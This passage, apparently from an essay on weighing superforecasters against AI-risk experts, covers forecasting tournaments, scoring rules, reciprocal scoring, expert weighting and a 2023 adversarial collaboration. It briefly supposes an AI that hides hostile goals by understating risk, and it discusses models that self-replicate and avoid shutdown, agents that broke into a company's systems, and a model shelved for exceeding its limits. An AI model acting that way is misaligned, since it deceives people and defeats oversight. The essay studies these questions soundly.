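| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 to 1 | 1.0002 to 1 |
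| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 9% | 1% | 9 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |

In every row, the likely outcome is weak evidence for the superforecasters and the unlikely one is strong evidence for the experts. Extinction would strongly favour the experts, but no one would be left to use that evidence. People would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but the evidence would come largely too late to help them decide whom to consult about preventing it. Of the four questions, only the one about AGI could give a strong result in time to be useful, but it concerns AGI's arrival rather than its dangers, and the result depends on one philosopher's opinion.

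The usual scoring method makes these differences even harder to see. Forecasting tournaments mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If humanity survives, a 3% forecast of extinction gets a penalty of 0.0009 and a 0.38% forecast gets about 0.00001. Both are far smaller than the 0.16 penalty for a single 60% forecast of an ordinary event that does occur. The Brier score also adds little penalty for extreme confidence that turns out to be wrong. If an event happens, a forecast of one in a thousand gets a penalty of 0.998 and a forecast of one in a million gets 0.999998, although the second probability was a thousand times lower. Logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would make the second penalty twice as large as the first.

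### Does short-range skill carry over?

The disputed forecasts can't be scored in time, so the case for relying on superforecasters depends on their skill carrying over from questions that can be scored. According to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022), the organisers of the tournaments where superforecasters showed that skill chose events they judged between 10% and 90% likely, such as the possible fall of Syria's Assad regime in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning team's average Brier scores (lower is better) were between 25% and 70% lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

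The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because such questions provide no information about rare disasters. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the programme never claimed to forecast rare disasters. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of superforecasting methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody had tested where this happens. Taleb prefers precaution to probability estimates, but Tetlock and colleagues argue that anyone deciding which threats deserve precautions is already judging, at least tacitly, how likely each one is.

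One reason the skill might not carry over is that forecasters get little feedback on very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 70% too often will find out within a few dozen questions, but one who says one in a thousand when the truth is one in a hundred thousand could go a lifetime without noticing. Ten thousand independent questions of that kind, which is more than anyone has answered, would produce about ten events if the first figure were right and probably none if the second were.

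Practice with short-range forecasts doesn't prepare people to judge how risk accumulates over long periods. If a danger has a constant probability f each year, its probability over T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. People commonly underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, so someone could be excellent at estimating next year's risk and still do badly at estimating the risk over 80 years.

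Direct evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce. According to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, people who made such forecasts in the past rarely stated how confident they were, had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and left no baseline for judging how hard the questions were.

One useful exception is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also answered questions about changes to national borders. The last outcomes were known by 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than generalists on that subject, but specialists had no advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell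 faster with time on the border questions, where expertise hadn't helped in the short range.

These results give some support to the AI experts. Nuclear proliferation is a technical security problem, and people who had studied it made better forecasts than well-informed outsiders. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so specialists could learn what distinguished a country that would try from one that wouldn't. Even someone with no special knowledge could see that Pakistan was a greater risk than Iceland. AI specialists have no earlier AI catastrophes to learn from in this way.

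The specialists' advantage also depended on how a few events turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war. The study had small samples and a flawed probability scale, and forecasters had to answer in a hurry. Its organisers had not expected to find any skill in forecasts 25 years ahead. They present the study as a reason for further research, which seems right.

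### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring tries to avoid the long wait. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Recruit forecasters who have strong records and care about getting things right.
2. Divide them into groups that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of another group.
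4. Pay the people whose predictions come closest.

The organisers can score the forecasts as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question concerns 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this method might produce good forecasts because, if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the true answer is the natural one for them to converge on without communicating.

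Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers could agree on a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and expect all hard-working forecasters to reach the same answer, then only the careful answer is stable.

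That last assumption is the weak point for AI. Careful people who study AI risk don't reach the same answer, which is why anyone needs the method in the first place. A formula in the same paper shows what happens when it fails. Each forecaster chooses a forecast f to make the following quantity as large as possible:

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

Here θ is the truth, m is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize for matching other people. Her best choice is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say:

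f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) / (α + π)

If she expects other people to be right on average, the two estimates are equal and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the risk of AI extinction is 10%, expects other people to say 1%, and values the prize three times as much as the truth, she will report 3.25%. The scheme would pull an unusual forecaster towards the crowd whether she was a crank or the only person who had understood the problem.

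The designers foresaw a milder version of this problem, in which one forecaster has information that other people lack. Their remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so the forecaster does better to assume that somebody will find it. This works for facts that persuade everyone who sees them, but less well for an argument that many people have already read and rejected.

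The 2022 tournament also asked participants for their own probabilities, so they could give an unpopular estimate of the risk and still earn the prize by correctly predicting that others would disagree. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the organisers largely relied on people with good records to give their own estimates honestly.

#### How well it works on questions with answers

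Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Everyone made forecasts for 30 June on ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group could win $100 for being close to the real outcomes, another could win it for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

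People paid for accuracy and people paid for matching the panel were almost equally accurate, and both groups beat the lottery group. Their median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which counted the whole range of each forecast instead of just the middle, people paid for accuracy had a small but statistically significant advantage. The seventeen superforecasters who took part scored −0.87 on the main measure, better than all three groups.

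The experiment shows that people work about as hard to predict good forecasters as they do to predict events. It doesn't show that the method leads to correct answers when the good forecasters have no way of finding them. The questions resolved within four weeks and covered subjects with plenty of past data. The superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes accurately, so someone trying to match them had good reason to look up last week's oil price. In the tournament's questions about 2100, the people whose views participants had to predict had no better way of finding the answers than anyone else.

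#### What it found about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction than the rest. For AI extinction, this was true within each group. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Their own long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, but their short-range forecasts weren't, so scores on short-range questions couldn't have distinguished them as better or worse forecasters.

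The reading most favourable to the sceptics is that predicting people's conclusions requires understanding their reasons, and that those who understood both sides' reasons were less worried. A worried specialist who expected superforecasters to say 3%, when they actually said 0.38%, had at least misjudged how convincing intelligent outsiders would find the arguments.

The objection is that the test rewards knowing what other people think, and someone can know that and still be wrong about the world. A campaign manager may predict an election result to within a percentage point without knowing whether the winner's economic policy will work. People also tend to assume that others think much as they do. If participants did so in the tournament, those with views near the medians would have scored well without any special insight, while those who thought the risk was 20% would have scored badly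 even if they were right.

This tendency alone wouldn't explain why the best predictors among the superforecasters gave estimates below their own group's median, but the way errors were measured might. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, someone who estimated 0.05% and assumed that everyone agreed would miss the superforecasters' 0.38% by only a third of a point. Someone who did the same with an estimate of 10% would miss it by more than nine points. If the organisers used ratios, the first error would be a factor of about eight and the second a factor of 26, so the penalty for high estimates would be much milder.

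Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend treating reciprocal scores warily, as imperfect substitutes for accuracy. They would trust the scores only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias in the estimates or help to predict real events. The 2025 results are discouraging. The participants who were most accurate on the 38 questions weren't less worried, as they should have been if skill at predicting opinion reflected a general forecasting ability that also makes people less worried. The relationship between reciprocal scores and low estimates may therefore come from something else, such as having ordinary opinions. Comparing each participant's reciprocal and accuracy scores on AI questions alone would help to settle this as more answers come in.

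### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Engineers have long used another substitute when nobody can test a question directly. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, described it in his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have applied his method to nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, among other subjects.

Each expert first answers test questions from the field, usually called seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. A volcanologist, for example, might estimate measurements from past eruptions. For each question, she gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst then gives her two scores.

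The first score measures calibration. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value fall below her lowest number, nine between her lowest and middle numbers, nine between her middle and highest numbers, and one above her highest. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored did. An exact match scores 1. Counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3 score about 0.10. Counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, with half the true values outside the expert's ranges, score about 0.0001.

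The second score measures how informative an expert's answers are, and it rises as the ranges get narrower. Without it, an expert could do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The weights determine how much each expert's answers count on the questions that nobody can check. Because calibration scores fall so steeply, one or two people often end up with most of the weight. Cooke and his critics have argued for years about how much better this method is than a simple average when both are tested on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

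The method depends on the test questions resembling the real one. Someone who can estimate the ash from one eruption can plausibly estimate it for another. For AI catastrophe, the available questions each cover only part of the problem, and the choice of questions would largely determine which group got more weight. In the tournament, for example, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts were clearly ahead on the four AI questions. An analyst who used AI benchmarks as test questions would give most of the weight to AI specialists, while one who used wars and elections might well give it to superforecasters. To defend either choice, the analyst would have to say which kind of knowledge matters most for AI catastrophe.

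A mixed set would be fairer. It could include AI benchmarks, the number and severity of accidents involving AI systems, how quickly governments respond to them, and the success of past attempts to contain dangerous technologies. Analysts would still have to choose the proportions, and their choice would reflect their view of which step to catastrophe is most uncertain. They could at least publish the weights under several mixtures, so readers could see whether the choice mattered.

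Track records can also cause problems when experts use them to decide which colleagues to listen to. Huang's *Track Records* presents a computer model of scientists trying to discover how biased a coin is. Each tosses the coin, makes errors of varying size in interpreting the results, and knows everyone's past accuracy exactly. Scientists who also partly adopted the opinions of the colleagues with the best records ended up less accurate as a group than scientists who relied only on their own tosses, and respect within the group was a poorer guide to who was right. This happened because everyone settled too early on the opinions of a few people. The effect may be weaker outside the model, since real scientists share data and arguments as well as conclusions. It is still a reason to collect each expert's estimate before publishing anyone's score, as Cooke's procedure allows.

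### AI systems as forecasters

If we choose forecasters by their records, we have no reason to consider only humans. If an AI system came to predict events better than superforecasters, anyone who had trusted superforecasters only for their accuracy should prefer the system, even on whether AI will kill everyone.

Researchers already compare language models with human forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that recent work calls a model "superforecaster-level" when it matches the combined answers of a group of expert forecasters, which is a higher standard than matching a typical member. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, is one such comparison. Its human baseline comes from 200 questions that the organisers put to forecasters in 2024, with each person answering a random 20.

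Superforecasters were still more accurate than AI systems in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). On questions taken from prediction markets, their error score was 0.40, against 0.59 for the closest AI system. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and AI systems have improved since then. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. It could happen sooner, because superforecasters and experts have both often underestimated AI.

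Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought such a win would mean little, and Good Judgment lists several of their reasons. The AI systems answer different questions from the ones people answered in 2024, so the organisers have to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where fast access to numbers helps more than judgement. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, and one of them will eventually pass the mark by luck. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in 50 independent attempts would be about 64%. These objections would matter little if a system repeatedly beat the same superforecasters by a wide margin on new questions.

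AI systems could in principle build up forecasting records that no person could. Researchers can now generate thousands of forecasting questions automatically, and a model trained only on text from before 2020 could answer questions about the years since. With ten thousand questions about rare events, researchers could check whether events the model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance happened about that often. Information from after the cutoff can leak into such tests, and the rare events would be coups or bank failures, not extinctions. Still, such a record would be better evidence of skill at judging small probabilities than any human forecaster can offer.

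Such a system might add little about AI extinction, though. Language models learn from text that includes the published estimates and the arguments about them, so their answers could easily repeat the range of opinion in that text. Developers also train the models further before release, and they have an interest in how their products answer questions about the danger.

A good record might also fail to show whether the system was honest about AI risk. If the worried specialists are right, a very capable AI could have goals that conflict with people's and a reason to understate the risk. It could forecast elections and oil prices accurately for years beforehand without hurting those goals. Only people who think this scenario far-fetched could therefore accept a reassuring answer from the system. A high estimate of the risk would be harder to dismiss as deception, because a system with hostile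 aims would have little to gain from alarming people.

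## Can argument between the groups show who is right?

The remaining kind of evidence on Goldman's list is the arguments that rival experts give for their own views and against each other's. A novice can learn from a debate by following the arguments or by noticing who argues better. Both are difficult when the subject is AI catastrophe.

Goldman calls these direct and indirect argumentative justification. A listener has direct justification when she has good reason to accept an argument's premises and can see that they support the conclusion. It then doesn't matter who made the argument. Novices can rarely manage this, because many premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning they belong to the expert's field and outsiders can't check them. Some esoteric premises use technical vocabulary, but others are in plain words. For example, anyone can understand the claim that an AI trained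 to be helpful might end up pursuing something else, but a novice can't tell whether it is true.

In indirect justification, the listener infers from the way someone argues that they probably know more, and from this that their conclusion is probably right. Suppose one expert has a reply to every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while he never has a reply to hers. A novice can't judge whether the replies are good, but greater knowledge would plausibly explain why she always has one. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise.

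He trusts quick, smooth answers less. They may show that a speaker has already thought about an objection, but coaching also produces them. Suppose a trained speaker sounds more fluent than her opponent in 95% of the debates where she knows more and in 90% of those where she knows less. Her fluency then favours the conclusion that she knows more by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. The chief executive of an AI company gets far more practice at answering questions in public than a superforecaster who works alone at home.

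### Four months of paid persuasion

Four months of paid discussion in the 2022 tournament did little to change either side's views, as Karger and colleagues report.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several people who thought the arguments had not had a proper hearing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were new to the argument that AI could cause human extinction and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. One participant noticed that team discussion dwindled. Peter McCluskey, the unusually worried superforecaster, admitted that he had come unprepared. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a standard topic, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think recent AI progress was hype.

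If these critics were right, the groups should have moved closer together once they had more time, better advocates and only one subject to discuss.

### The 2023 collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had the groups argue in a 22-person study, which Karger described in his interview. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and they try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

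The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, or others in the effective altruism community had recommended them. Neither group was typical, because the sceptics had already heard months of argument without becoming alarmed, and the concerned participants were chosen partly for their ability to present their case well.

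The study was about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

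| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the groups' medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The most worried sceptic still gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group.

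Argument seems to have caused little of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Another now thought that an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely, and the sixth gave no reason. Not counting one who was correcting a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

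Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers who had taken part in such projects were asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Did the groups understand each other?

The organisers tested four explanations for the disagreement:

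1. The groups had not engaged with each other's arguments or had not understood them.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They had different views of the world that went beyond AI.

To test whether the groups understood each other, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The lists largely matched. Both groups listed the sceptics' arguments that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for high risk is mostly theoretical. Both also listed the concerned group's arguments that AI is improving quickly, that nobody knows how to make it reliably pursue human goals, and that competition makes developers careless. But sceptics more often credited the other side with a precautionary argument, that very bad outcomes deserve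 attention even if they are unlikely. The concerned participants relied on it much less because they didn't think the outcome was unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results moderate evidence against the first explanation. That seems fair, because people can summarise an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. A stricter test, like the one Collins took with the gravitational-wave physicist, would have sceptics answer new questions as a concerned person would, and have concerned judges try to spot the impostors.

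The results are discouraging for a novice who wants to use Goldman's indirect method. Dialectical superiority requires one side to run out of replies, and neither did. When sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, concerned participants replied that survival would require many things to go right. A novice might give the sceptics credit for working more than twice as many hours as the concerned participants, but the sceptics had more assigned reading, and many of the concerned participants already worked on the subject.

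### How to score a crux

Participants looked for cruxes to test whether the groups' expectations for the next few years explained the gap. A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. Four questions received about an hour each.

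For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated the implied risk if the event didn't happen. They could do this because a consistent person's current estimate equals the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by their likelihood.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen. If it does, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%:

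0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A valuable crux must have a reasonable chance of happening and must also make a large difference. The organisers combined these in a score called value of information. Their published examples match the standard formula for the uncertainty in a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

H is zero when someone is certain and highest when p is 50%. The value of the crux is how much she expects H to fall when she learns the answer.

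| | Chance of this result | Her estimate of the risk | Uncertainty H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows the answer | | 25% | 0.2442 |
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.1009 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.2642 |

Her average uncertainty afterwards is 0.2315, which is 0.0127 lower than before. Knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove the whole 0.2442, so resolving this crux provides about 5% of what she could learn. The answer might cut her estimate by three-quarters, but on average it leaves most of her uncertainty because she expects the event not to happen.

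The most informative question was worth about this much for the median concerned participant. For the median sceptic it was worth nearly 10%, but of a much smaller amount of uncertainty. A sceptic can't expect to change her mind much without contradicting her current estimate. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, her possible later estimates must average 0.1%. She can give at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 1%, because that possibility alone brings the average to 0.1%. So a low score for her best crux doesn't show that she is closed-minded.

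### The best shared crux

The organisers used a related score to measure whether the answer to a question would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant closer together, and calculated it for all 121 such pairs. The highest-scoring question was whether METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a test environment.

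The pair with the middle score on this question were a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael (both names are aliases).

| | Risk now | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael will be further apart than they are now if evaluators find the abilities, and closer if they don't. The organisers combined the pair's forecasts of the finding into a probability of 22%. At that probability, the gap afterwards would average about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, resolving the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

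Most of the expected agreement would therefore come from concerned people worrying less if nothing dangerous appeared by 2030. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators did find the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening.

Several popular topics made no difference to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean for risk if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others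 reasoned that it would show AI was becoming dangerously powerful.

### What would change each side's mind

Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would worry them more. Besides METR's findings, they named an AI deliberately influencing a democratic election and developers having to disable an expensive system because it was seeking power. The concerned group cared more about research on controlling AI. If most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed that someone had found a solution that should work in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change.

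For each group, the most informative question to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about those researchers, seven said the answer would make no difference to them. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". If each group learns mainly from its own members, even good arguments from the other side will have little effect.

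A second study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked for better cruxes by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. It asked them which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective, but it provided only about 6% of the information that knowing the final outcome would.

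The superforecasters again preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had made AI safe. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether their professional backgrounds or their existing opinions caused the difference.

Some events since 2023 resemble the demonstrations that sceptics asked for. AI agents have broken into another company's systems, and a developer has shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. These incidents count against the idea that AI systems will only do what their developers want, but neither is an evaluator's finding that a model has all three abilities in the METR question. Such a finding might not persuade every sceptic. One said in 2023 that the abilities might be very weak, and that people would probably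 improve their safeguards after discovering them. Some concerned participants said the finding would reassure them, because the evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

The LEAP surveys closed before the break-in of July 2026, so they can't show how it affected opinion. Superforecasters on that panel had already raised their estimates of AI's future importance, but rapid technical progress, rather than incidents, could explain that. Asking the 22 participants from 2023 the same questions again would better test whether the sceptics change their minds when they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues propose a similar follow-up to their own study as its questions begin to resolve in 2030, but there is already enough new evidence to make a first attempt worthwhile.

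### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting a long delay. AI might still need people for many important tasks, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might improve much more slowly than software. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

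The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The figures for the separate periods need not add up to the total, because each is a median.)

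The groups' final median estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, but by a factor of less than five when less extreme outcomes were also included. Extending the period to a thousand years closes most of the remaining gap.

This agreement isn't evidence that either group is right, because nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and many participants said they had little confidence in such distant predictions. But it does show that "sceptic" is a misleading label for someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of eventually doing humanity terrible harm.

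### Why didn't they converge?

In theory, perfectly rational people in this position would have agreed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people who start with identical probabilities cannot continue to disagree once their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. Real people rarely meet these conditions, and the paper describes the assumption of identical starting probabilities as especially doubtful. The main explanations for the deadlock can be understood as different ways of failing to meet these conditions.

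Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As the previous section described, the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, which fits this explanation. A sceptic forecasting 2100 is equally safe from embarrassment, though, so the same bias could affect either side. In the 2023 study, several concerned participants lowered their estimates when governments reacted better than they had expected, which suggests that the bias has limits. If confirmation-seeking is the main cause, a novice should have less confidence in both groups' long-range estimates and more in individuals who respond to evidence against their own view. Superforecasters may have learned to do this over years of having their forecasts scored, but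 they might not do it on a question that nobody can score in their lifetime.

The groups may also disagree because they trust different kinds of reasoning. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. If so, the better judges are those who are right about how reliable these arguments are. Predictions based on theory have been both right and wrong in the past. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nine years before anyone produced a self-sustaining one. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted from population growth that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade.

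The Institute proposes studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. The results could help a novice without requiring them to form an opinion about AI. The researchers would need to choose past arguments without knowing how they turned out, because people mostly remember the most striking successes and failures.

The groups may also have started from different assumptions about the world. The Institute reports that sceptics tended to assume the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

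People with different starting points can agree about every piece of new evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, a concerned person puts it at 25%, and both accept that a new finding is 10 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptic should move to about 1% and the concerned person to about 77%. Their estimates are now closer as a ratio but much further apart in percentage points, though neither person has reasoned badly. To move the sceptic from 0.1% to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if catastrophe is coming. If different starting points are the main cause of the deadlock, refusing to move isn't a sign of poor judgement in either group, and a novice can't learn from watching them argue which group started from the better assumption.

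## Can any test of expertise avoid assuming the answer?

None of the five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list favours one group without a further assumption, such as that AI benchmarks are a better guide to the danger than elections are. A cleverer test might not need such an assumption, though there is also an argument that every test does.

### The dilemma

Suppose someone proposes trusting people who have a certain feature, such as a good forecasting record or years of work on AI safety. The argument against any such proposal goes like this:

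1. The test is useful only if people with the feature are more likely to be right about AI catastrophe.
2. Whoever proposes it must support that link either with claims about AI risk or with neutral facts alone.
3. If the support includes claims about AI risk, the side that denies those claims will reject the test.
4. If it consists only of neutral facts, someone still has to show that those facts are relevant to AI risk.
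5. Showing this requires claims about AI risk, so one side will reject the test after all.

Knowledge of the safety literature is a good test of expertise only if that literature is largely right, which sceptics deny. A record of forecasting elections accurately is neutral, since anyone can look up the scores, but worried specialists will question its relevance to controlling a hostile AI.

The argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the two sides agree on some claims about AI risk. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100. Levy, who is pessimistic about novices' chances of choosing well, notes that judging between two experts may take less expertise than answering their question from scratch, because the judge can build on what they agree about. Neither side would object to a test based on claims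 they share. But the groups agree mostly about what AI will be able to do, so such a test would mainly identify the people who are best at predicting that.

It is also possible to have some reason to think a test relevant without knowing anything about AI. Jurors know from ordinary life that eyesight matters to a witness's reliability. Similarly, a novice might notice that people who forecast well on many unrelated subjects tend to do well on new ones, and expect the same to hold for AI. AI catastrophe could be an exception, but a test can be useful even if its relevance is uncertain. Suppose a test would pick the better group 90% of the time if it were relevant and 50% of the time if it weren't, and a novice gives a 30% chance that it is relevant. She should expect it to pick the better group with this probability:

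0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%

The result is evidence of about 1.6 to 1 (0.62/0.38), which is weak but better than nothing. The difficulty is in choosing the 30%, because someone already worried about AI would probably choose a different number from someone who wasn't.

The most serious flaw in the argument is the inference that a test assumes the answer if one side will reject it. Worried specialists might reject a test that an undecided person could reasonably accept, and such a test isn't circular. Similarly, a witness's good eyesight is still relevant even if the defendant objects. So the dilemma is less of a problem for a novice making up her own mind than for a government that wants a test both sides will accept.

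### Judging opponents without using the dispute

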